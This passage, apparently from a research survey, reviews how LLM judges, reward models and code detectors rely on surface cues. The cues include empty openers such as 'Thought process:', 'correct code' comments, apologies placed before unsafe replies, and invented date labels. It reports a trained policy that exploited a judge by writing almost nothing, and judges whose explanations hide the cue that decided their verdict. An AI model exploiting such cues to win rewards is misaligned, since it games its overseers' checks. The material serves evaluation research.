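However, a model that scored only fluency could pass the style test. When GPT-4o rephrases a fluent solution, the result is still fluent, so such a model would give both versions about the same score. The test shows that the two models don't depend on particular phrasings. To test whether they rely on fluency, the researchers would have had to make correct solutions read badly.

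Their results for altered numbers are harder to reconcile with the conclusion. That test changes numbers in the question but not a word of the solution, so the solution reads as well as before, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. Comparing a solution with its question is part of checking it, even if one stretches "fluency" to include agreement between the two.

Shihab and colleagues provide further evidence that reward models don't just detect fluency. In about half of their solutions, a language model had inserted an error near the middle while keeping the original style. Reviewers checked a sample of 200 and found that 98% kept the tone and format. For four of the five reward models, scores still correlated with correctness at 0.38 to 0.43. If correct and incorrect solutions were equally common and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a correct solution would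 outscore an incorrect one about 72% to 75% of the time. But the incorrect solutions also ended in wrong answers, so a model might have recognised the answer as wrong without finding the faulty step.

The evidence on single steps is less favourable to the reward models. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. The process reward model ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but caught only 21.2% of the wrong ones, and an RLHFlow model accepted 95.0% and caught 13.0%. The two figures would add up to 100% for a model that accepted steps at random. They add up to 117% for ReasonEval-7B and 108% for the RLHFlow model, so these models could barely tell correct steps from wrong ones. GPT-4o, prompted to do the same task, reached 141%.

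Song and colleagues ranked seven process reward models by how well they chose correct solutions and by how well they found errors. There was almost no association between the two rankings (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). Math-Shepherd had the lowest score for finding errors but chose correct solutions slightly more often than Qwen's 7B model.

The evidence best supports the view that these models do part of the checking. Some detect when a solution's numbers disagree with the question, and some detect many unfounded assumptions, but they miss other errors that a full check would find. The verifier in the earlier example, which multiplies only the last digits, also does a partial check. We still don't know how much fluency adds to the scores, because none of these studies varied fluency and validity independently.

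An experiment that did so would need four versions of each solution: fluent and valid ($FV$), clumsy and valid ($CV$), fluent and invalid ($FI$), and clumsy and invalid ($CI$). If $s$ is the average score of a version, the effects of validity and fluency are

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{FV}-s_{FI}) + (s_{CV}-s_{CI})\big], \qquad F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{FV}-s_{CV}) + (s_{FI}-s_{CI})\big].$$

Let $V$ be the average score difference between valid and invalid versions, and $F$ the average difference between fluent and clumsy ones. A pure fluency detector would have $V = 0$, and a pure validity checker would have $F = 0$. The most informative comparison is between the clumsy valid version and the fluent invalid one, because the two kinds of model would rank them in opposite orders. Suppose the average scores are 0.9 for fluent valid versions, 0.6 for clumsy valid, 0.7 for fluent invalid and 0.4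 for clumsy invalid. Then $V$ is 0.2 and $F$ is 0.3, so the model responds to validity but still scores a well-written invalid proof above a badly written valid one.

The experiment would also have to prevent the model from relying on easier rules. The faulty step should use only numbers that fit the question, and the valid and invalid versions should end in the same answer. Readers would need to confirm that the clumsy versions were still valid, and the researchers should compare the altered step's scores before combining them with those of the other steps.

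Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build something close to the fluent half of this design. They corrupt one step in a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. For most types of error, the prover confirms that the new step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. It then recomputes the later steps to fit the corrupted one, and both chains are turned into ordinary prose with the same names and background. The text after the error stays coherent, so a verifier can no longer find the error by looking for a break in the flow.

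Chi and Wang asked general-purpose language models to find the first invalid step in 100 such solutions of 7 to 10 steps, where guessing would succeed about 12% of the time. GPT-4o found it in 16% of them, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Recent general models can find many errors in fluent, coherent text. The process reward models in the earlier studies are much smaller. Running them on these pairs, with clumsy versions added, would measure both effects.

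## Which surface cues sway language-model judges?

A language model that can find a faulty step in a proof may still, as a judge, accept a response that contains nothing to check. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a policy they were training with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge ended up writing little more than "Thought process:". They then measured how often various judges accept such responses.

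### Responses with no content

Each judge received a question, the correct reference answer and one of ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. Four responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were the openers "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution", the last in four languages. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

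The table shows how often five of these models accepted an empty response, as a percentage averaged over the ten responses. The first two benchmarks contain general questions, and the others contain math problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition math (AIME).

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
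| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 |

Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter of the empty responses to AIME problems and a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems, although both it and o1 looked almost immune on the first benchmark. The pattern also differs between judges, since AIME was the safest benchmark for GPT-4o and the worst for Claude 4. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the newest judges.

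Judges with similarly high accuracy on ordinary responses can differ widely in how often they accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o both judged about 94% of responses correctly on VerifyBench, the benchmark of human-checked verdicts described earlier. But averaged over the five benchmarks in the table, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty responses and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A test made of real attempts at an answer can't reveal this difference, because real attempts are rarely empty.

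*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers. One language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. One exception is a mathematics reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In another study the survey cites, verifiers that write out their verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that output only a score were robust.

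### Size, written reasoning and the question

A larger judge isn't reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts on real responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The acceptance rate for empty responses rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Overall, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of the empty responses, compared with 66.8% for the largest.

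Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models answer the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own instead of with the response they are judging. A capable model's answer will usually match the reference, so the model returns YES whatever the response contains. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

A judge may accept an empty response because it has solved the problem itself. Removing the question from the prompt, which left only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must cause many of the errors there. If the explanation is right, judges should also accept fewer empty responses on harder problems. Qwen2.5-72B did so across the three mathematics benchmarks, but Llama-3-70B and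 Claude 4 accepted more.

Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict, and took a majority vote over five attempts. The combination had mixed effects, and their results don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. For Qwen2.5-72B, the false positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K and hardly changed on AIME (3.9% and 4.2%).

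The smaller model's results fit the idea that written reasoning helps the judge solve the problem. If it writes out the steps, a model of that size can solve most school arithmetic problems but few AIME problems. The vote couldn't correct the error on GSM8K because the error appeared in most of the five attempts.

In mathematics, leaving out the question is a precaution that has little downside, and Zhao and colleagues recommend it. In other subjects, a judge may need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers are equivalent.

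### Labels that change the verdict but not the explanation

Judges often explain their verdicts, and in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could find shortcuts by reading those explanations. They gave six judges pairs of responses and asked for the better one, with a short reason. One hundred pairs were answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection taken from a Reddit forum, and another hundred were creative writing from LitBench.

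After each response, the prompt included an invented label. For example, it might state that one response dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, or that an educated person had written one and an uneducated person the other. The experimenters then swapped the labels and left the texts alone. For labels $a$ and $b$, they report

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first response wins} \mid a, b) - P(\text{first response wins} \mid b, a),$$

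where the label of the first response comes first. A judge that ignores the labels has a shift of zero. The measure can understate how many verdicts changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If swapping the labels changes 30 verdicts out of 100 in favour of $a$ and 10 in favour of $b$, the shift is 20 points, although 40 verdicts changed.

They also counted how often the judge's reason mentioned the label. Positive shifts favour the newer text, the educated author, and a human author over a language model. The results for creative writing follow, in percent.

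| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned | Source: shift | Source: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 | 11 | 0 |

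The date label determined at least 71% of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, but none of the model's reasons mentioned the label. Judges also favoured texts with an older author, and none of their reasons on LitBench mentioned age. Gender labels had little effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points, which gives an idea of how large a shift can arise by chance.

Factual questions produced smaller shifts on average (18 points, compared with 23) and more mentions of the date. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, yet both had shifts of more than 30 points. So a judge that mentions a cue may rely on it as heavily as one that doesn't.

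A judge can also mention a cue without relying on it. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons and Gemma in 25%, but their shifts for ethnicity were −3 and 0. Someone who audited these judges by reading their reasons would have suspected an ethnicity bias that didn't affect the results and missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent dates.

The answer format may have contributed. The instructions listed the verdict before the reason, and a judge that follows that order has fixed its verdict before it writes the explanation. The instructions also asked for a concise reason, which leaves little room for minor factors, though the date was more than a minor factor for Claude 3 Haiku.

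It is sometimes reasonable for a judge to use a label. An answer to a scientific question is more likely to be out of date if it was written in 1950, and a judge that can't check the facts might sensibly take the date into account. Using the label is harder to justify for a short story, where the judge should assess the text itself. In both cases, an explanation that omits a label that affected the verdict misleads readers about why one response won.

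### Comments and names in code

A program's author can write claims into the code that are similar to the labels an evaluator puts in the prompt. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 beginner-level programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed all comments from the solutions, then made changes that don't affect what a program does. Judges reasoned in writing, then decided whether each program solved its task.

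A comment reading "correct code" most consistently raised acceptance. With the comment, Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance rate rose from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct Python programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for incorrect ones. GPT-4o's rates rose less, from 84.7% to 92.2% for correct programs and from 36.9% to 49.0% for incorrect ones.

The comment made Llama more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, because half of the programs were correct and it had been rejecting too many of them. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show this as an improvement, even though the comment more than doubled the number of incorrect programs that Llama accepted.

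Comments could also make judges more likely to reject code. When a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o accepted only 59.8% of correct Java programs, down from 86.5%. Comments suggesting that a beginner wrote the code also tended to lead to rejections, while comments crediting an expert had weaker and less consistent effects.

Other changes affected the code rather than the comments. Replacing variable names with random 24-letter strings made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more Python programs, including incorrect ones. Even random two-letter names had this effect, and longer names strengthened it. Adding eight functions that the program never calls also raised the share of incorrect programs Gemini accepted, from 36.5% to 53%. These functions made the programs about five times as long, so the judge may have been responding to length.

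Larger models were not consistently more robust here either. A misleading task description changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 16.1, but the "correct code" comment affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter one.

Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini to write test cases before deciding. The average effect of the six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points for incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. Gemini's accuracy on unaltered programs also dropped, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

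### Apologies in unsafe replies

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology usually accompanies a safe reply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, separated the two by putting an apology before a reply that complied with the request. In their example, the chatbot apologises, says it cannot respond, and then writes the requested posts about a conspiracy theory.

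Eleven judges compared each original reply with its apologetic copy and chose the safer one or declared a tie. The two are equally safe, so a good judge should choose a tie or favour each about equally often. The net win rate, the share of wins for the apologetic copy minus its share of losses, was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by at least 39 points. The other two were both made by Cohere. Command R Plus almost always chose a tie, while Command R favoured the original, with a net win rate of −49%.

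In this test, the two replies differ only in the apology. To measure its effect when replies also differ in substance, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. That model's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points, while repeating the evaluation unchanged moved win rates by less than 1 point. But 15 points is far less than 97, so the judges did use other information when they had it.

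Reply order, by contrast, had little effect on most judges when the two replies were identical, but it shifted win rates by up to 29 points when the replies came from different models. A test that used only identical replies would therefore have missed most of the problem with order and exaggerated the problem with apologies.

Length had little effect in this study. When a language model reworded a reply to make it longer without changing its meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Fake citations tended to count against a reply.

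The judges agreed with the human majority in 62% to 71% of cases. Larger models agreed more often, but judges with higher agreement weren't reliably more resistant to these cues. If most safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match people's verdicts by looking for apologies.

### Does agreement between judges help?

Developers can combine several judges by vote. Voting cancels biases that point in different directions, but it preserves those that most of the judges share. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three models partly so that one model's preference for the first reply would offset another's preference for the second. The panel was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the replies still affected its judgments.

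Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of language-model judges provides. Nine models from seven developers classified 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each labeled by 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of those people, then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges.

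Suppose each of $k$ judges has the same error variance $v$ and every pair has an error correlation of $\rho$. The average of their errors then has variance $\frac{v}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho]$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting these equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

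All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous errors would have been extremely rare. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When the judges reasoned in writing first, their errors became more correlated (0.456), and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Using models from different developers didn't help much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors.

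Stronger and more recent judges have even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 along with three Gemini models and several small open models. These are the results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
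|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has the most independent information, but the three strongest judges give a more accurate majority vote, so the effective number alone does not predict accuracy. On 300 safety comparisons, GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy individually, but taking their majority vote lowered accuracy to 68%.

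Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of the high correlation. If three good judges all give the right verdict on a mislabeled pair, they are all scored as making the same error. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge gets those pairs right but makes independent errors on another 4%. Each judge then appears to be 92% accurate, and any two judges' errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation for a panel of small models, but those models made so many real errors that a few wrong labels would matter much less.

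Correlated errors also don't show that the judges share a surface cue, since they may all find the same questions hard. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that shared cues explain much of the correlation on writing tasks. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored texts by 32 language models. They ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had an average correlation of 0.72. The models were easy to rank because each model's scores were averaged over 100 texts and the models ranged from incoherent to very good.

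One of the texts was a pitch to investors for a company selling private school tutoring in China, set after the government banned such businesses in 2021. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, with praise for the formatting and confident projections. When the experimenters required each judge to first write down relevant background knowledge and its own scoring criteria, Claude's score fell to 6.5, GPT's was 3.7, and Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

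This procedure also lowered agreement more widely, from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement depended largely on surface features. But the judges were also using different criteria from one another, which would lower agreement even if their original scores had been well founded. In a separate comparison, giving the judges only shared headings for their criteria restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues argue that the new procedure didn't just add noise, because it raised agreement in education and academic writing and lowered it in literature. That fits their view, but it would also happen if judges tend to write similar criteria for academic texts and different ones for stories.

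Agreement between judges also predicts agreement with people better on some rating scales than on others. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges rated answers to questions about culture. They agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another on the quality of the answers, but 58% and 66% as well on two scales that were more subjective.

### Shortcuts without a training set

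The standard definition of a shortcut refers to training data, but a prompted judge has no training data for its task. The cues in these experiments probably affect such judges for different reasons, and some fit the definition better than others.

The apology is the cue most like an ordinary shortcut. Refusals often begin with an apology in the text and feedback used to train language models, so a judge could have learned to associate the two without any training in safety evaluation. Putting an apology before a harmful reply breaks this association, much as researchers reverse a correlation to test a trained classifier. Command R favors replies without the apology, which suggests that the association depends on how a developer trains a model, but nobody has traced it to particular training data.

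A comment that credits an expert, or a label with a date, works more like testimony. Language models are supposed to use the information in their prompts, and a person might also trust an answer more after learning that an expert wrote it. Whether a judge is wrong to rely on such information depends on who supplies it. A judge can reasonably use a date that the evaluator has checked, but a comment that says "correct code" is worthless as evidence when whoever wrote the code can add it to any program.

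The empty responses fit the definition of shortcut learning least well. An opener such as "Thought process:" often precedes a correct solution, so a judge could learn it as a cue, but a blank space has no such connection with correctness. If a judge accepts a blank space because it solved the problem itself and then compared the wrong two answers, it has carried out the wrong task.

Training a judge for the task makes the definition easier to apply, but it doesn't determine whether the judge will be robust. Zhao and colleagues also tested three existing models trained to compare responses with reference answers. Multi-sub RM accepted 1.1% of the empty responses overall, while General-Verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the MATH problems.

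## How do shifted data and rewritten inputs expose a shortcut?

A verifier that checks the intended property should meet two requirements. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the surface of an answer (*invariance*), and it should change when an edit changes only the property (*sensitivity*). Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, state both requirements for models that look for security flaws in code. Let $g(c)$ be the true verdict on a piece of code $c$, $f(c)$ the model's verdict, and $t$ an edit. If the model judged the original correctly, then

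$$f(t(c)) = f(c) \ \text{ when } g(t(c)) = g(c), \qquad f(t(c)) \neq f(c) \ \text{ when } g(t(c)) \neq g(c).$$

A verifier can pass one of these tests without checking anything. Suppose the question is 37 × 48 and the answer reads "Let me double-check. The result is 1,776." One edit deletes the first sentence, which leaves the answer correct. Another keeps that sentence but changes the result to 1,786, which is wrong.

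| Verifier | Phrase deleted (should accept) | Result changed (should reject) | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | accepts | accepts | pass | fail |
| Accepts only an exact copy of a stored answer | rejects | rejects | fail | pass |
| Looks for the phrase | rejects | accepts | fail | fail |
| Checks only the last digit | accepts | accepts | pass | fail |
| Does the multiplication | accepts | rejects | pass | pass |

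The results also depend on which edits the tester tries. The last-digit verifier would have passed the sensitivity test if the wrong result had been 1,775, and the phrase verifier would have passed the invariance test if the edit had reworded only the second sentence.

### Data that break the rule

One way to run such tests is to build a dataset in which the suspected cue no longer predicts the right answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built one, HANS, for natural language inference in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words occur in the premise. A model following this rule would wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

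The training data did little to steer models away from the rule. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. About half of the exceptions had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify those correctly with a second shortcut.

HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis repeats consecutive words from the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "The actor danced". In the other, it repeats a complete clause, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" seems to imply "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the examples, so a model that always follows the rule scores 50%.

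"Right for the Wrong Reasons" used the HANS dataset to test four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but when it wasn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The average over both halves of HANS would look much like guessing, but splitting the results by the correct answer shows that the models were following a rule.

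Difficulty can't explain why the models failed on only one kind of HANS example. The sentences may be harder overall, since crowd workers scored 76% on a sample, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But the workers did about equally well on the entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%). The models' designs weren't the main obstacle either. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, three of the four models did very well on HANS. The fourth ignores word order and failed where order matters.

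### Reversing a planted cue

With existing datasets, testers have to guess which cues a model has learned. Experimenters can avoid this by planting a cue in the training data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Of Chains and Gains* with models that judge image quality. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by reinforcement learning on distorted photographs, rewarding it when its score was close to the image's average human rating.

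The experimenters added a line of text to the prompt without changing the images. In one version, they wrote that the image came from a good-quality source or a bad one. In about 90% of the training examples, the "good" text accompanied a highly rated image and the "bad" text a poorly rated one. Three other cues worked the same way: a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, a neutral sentence that appeared eight times or once, and an arbitrary letter A or B.

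For each cue, they also trained a control model on the same images in the same order, but with shuffled texts that predicted nothing. They then tested both models with the cue aligned as in training, reversed, and removed. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Cue | Trained with cue: aligned | Reversed | Removed | Control: aligned | Reversed | Removed |
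|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source description | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Text length | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.822 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.818 |

All four models trained with a predictive cue beat their controls when the cue was aligned, so a benchmark containing the same cue would have ranked them as better judges of images than the controls. When the cue was reversed, all four did worse than their controls.

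Testing only on prompts without the extra text would have missed the shortcut in the model trained on text length. On those prompts it scored 0.827, slightly above its control, so it had learned to judge images about as well. But it still relied on text length when the extra text was present, and its correlation fell to 0.594 when that cue was misleading.

The near-zero correlation after reversal suggests that the evidence from the image and the misleading text roughly cancelled out. If the model had followed only the source description, reversing the descriptions should have made the correlation strongly negative. The correlation of 0.781 without the text also suggests that the model had learned about the images, though perhaps slightly less than the control, which scored 0.821.

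The control models matter because a fall on reversed data can have other causes. Before any of this training, Qwen already gave higher scores to images with favourable descriptions. Its correlation was 0.727 with the source descriptions aligned and 0.407 with them reversed, and for preliminary ratings it fell from 0.823 to −0.315. Testing the trained models alone would not have shown whether the experiment had taught them to use the cue. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the control's results:

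$$I = (\rho_{\text{cue, aligned}} - \rho_{\text{control, aligned}}) - (\rho_{\text{cue, reversed}} - \rho_{\text{control, reversed}}).$$

If a model has simply become better at judging images, its lead over the control should remain after the reversal, and $I$ should be near zero. $I$ is $0.058 - (-0.846) \approx 0.90$ for source descriptions, 0.30 for text length, and 0.046 for the letters.

The last figure is small, and Li and colleagues trained only one pair of models per cue, but a direct comparison also shows an effect. Switching the letter on the same image changed the average score by 0.108 points on a scale from 1 to 5 for the model trained with the cue and by 0.004 for its control. Switching the source description changed it by 1.36 points for the model trained with that cue and by 0.006 for its control. Training with shuffled descriptions had almost eliminated Qwen's original sensitivity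 to them.

### Rewriting the inputs of reward models

Rewriting test inputs is usually easier than retraining an existing reward model with a planted cue. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to the pairs of replies in RewardBench. Some add fixed text or punctuation, such as ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. The rest each target one subject, for example by shortening the variable names in a program.

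They tested 11 models. Seven were reward models that output a score, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were language models trained to choose between replies. These ten were all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The last was GPT-4o, which they prompted to choose between replies.

Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings, because many edits could justify a different score. A reply wrapped in twenty quotation marks looks worse, so a reward model may reasonably score it lower. But if both replies have the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

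Accuracy fell substantially for every type of model, including large ones, and in many cases below 50%. The scoring model that did best on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so some of these changes in rank may reflect small differences in accuracy, but they make the leaderboard a poor guide to which model will do best on slightly different text.

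The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every incorrect one has it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. One model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. A model that used only the format would have fallen from 100% to 0%, so this one also used other information. Swapping the formats still changed its choice in at least a fifth of the pairs.

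Other transformations are harder to interpret. One encodes the question by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A model that fails here may be unable to decode the question rather than relying on a shortcut. Another puts the better reply in front of the question and tells the model to ignore the added text. With this change, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' conventionally trained reward model fell from 85.5% to 28.2%. The model might rely on a shortcut, or it might be penalising the better reply for repeating text it was told to ignore.

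The same reward model lost only 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat when the inputs were paraphrased, compared with an average of 15.9 under the other transformations. A developer who tested only paraphrases would have concluded that the model was fairly robust. Training on paraphrases reduced both losses, as a later section explains.

### Detectors that nearly pass one test and fail the other

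Risse and Böhme tested six models on both requirements. The models classify functions written in C as vulnerable or safe, and the main dataset, Devign, has about 26,000 functions from two open-source projects. To test invariance, they made changes that don't affect what a function does, such as renaming it, adding comments or inserting code that never runs. On average, these changes reduced accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, from 65.7%.

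That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that always answered "safe" would score about 54%, the share of functions with that label. The detectors scored only 11 points higher, and the edits removed more than a fifth of this advantage. The average also combines edits with very different effects. Renaming and extra spaces changed the scores little, but adding an empty function and a call to it lowered one detector's score by 18 points.

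For sensitivity, Risse and Böhme paired each vulnerable function with the version that programmers had written to fix it. Average accuracy fell to 43.4%. If a share $r$ of the pairs gets two right verdicts, a share $w$ gets two wrong ones, and the rest get the same verdict for both versions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r - w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - w).$$

A detector that always gave the same answer before and after the fix would score 50%. At 43.4%, $r - w$ is −0.13, so the detectors got both versions in a pair wrong more often than they got both right. For the worst detector, which scored 29.4%, $r - w$ was −0.41. This suggests that the detectors followed a cue that the fixes tend to strengthen, although the results don't identify the cue.

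Some of the labels are wrong, so even a perfect detector could not score 100%. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 supposedly vulnerable functions, they could confirm a flaw in 68. If a function never had a flaw, both versions are safe, and a perfect detector would be marked wrong on one of them. If a share $v$ of the pairs have real flaws, it would score $(1+v)/2$, which is 84% for $v = 0.68$. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) later checked 100 functions from the same dataset and confirmed flaws in only 47, which gives 73.5%. Both figures are far above 43.4%.

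Their follow-up raises a more serious problem with the test. They examined functions from three popular datasets and confirmed 151 as vulnerable. In every case, a reader would need to see other parts of the program to know that the flaw was real. One function, for instance, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere and crashes if that number is zero, but other code may already rule that out. No detector can reliably decide such cases from the function alone, however well it reasons.

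A sensitivity test is fair only if the input contains enough information to determine the right verdict. A weaker test might still work here, which is to check only whether the detector gives the original function a higher risk score than the fixed one. If the fix adds a check for zero, the new function should be no riskier than the old one. This test would rely on the relative order of two inputs, as Wu and colleagues did with replies.

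The missing context also makes the detectors' success on the ordinary benchmarks suspicious. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, with no information about the code's structure, and it performed about as well as the leading detectors. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers, this result proves only that the datasets contain cues.

Developers can also train a detector to pass an invariance test while it still relies on cues. When Risse and Böhme trained the detectors on edited code, they recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign, but only if the test used the same kind of edit. When the test used a different kind, the average accuracy loss grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points. Testers therefore need some edits that the developers didn't use in training.

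### When a rewrite changes too much

A rewritten input tests invariance only if the correct verdict stays the same. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked language models to polish scientific claims, then had 11 open models check each claim against a table or figure. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, in contrast to the large drops in reWordBench. But rewriting claims in a more cautious tone made all 11 models more likely to call them supported, by 2 to 9 percentage points.

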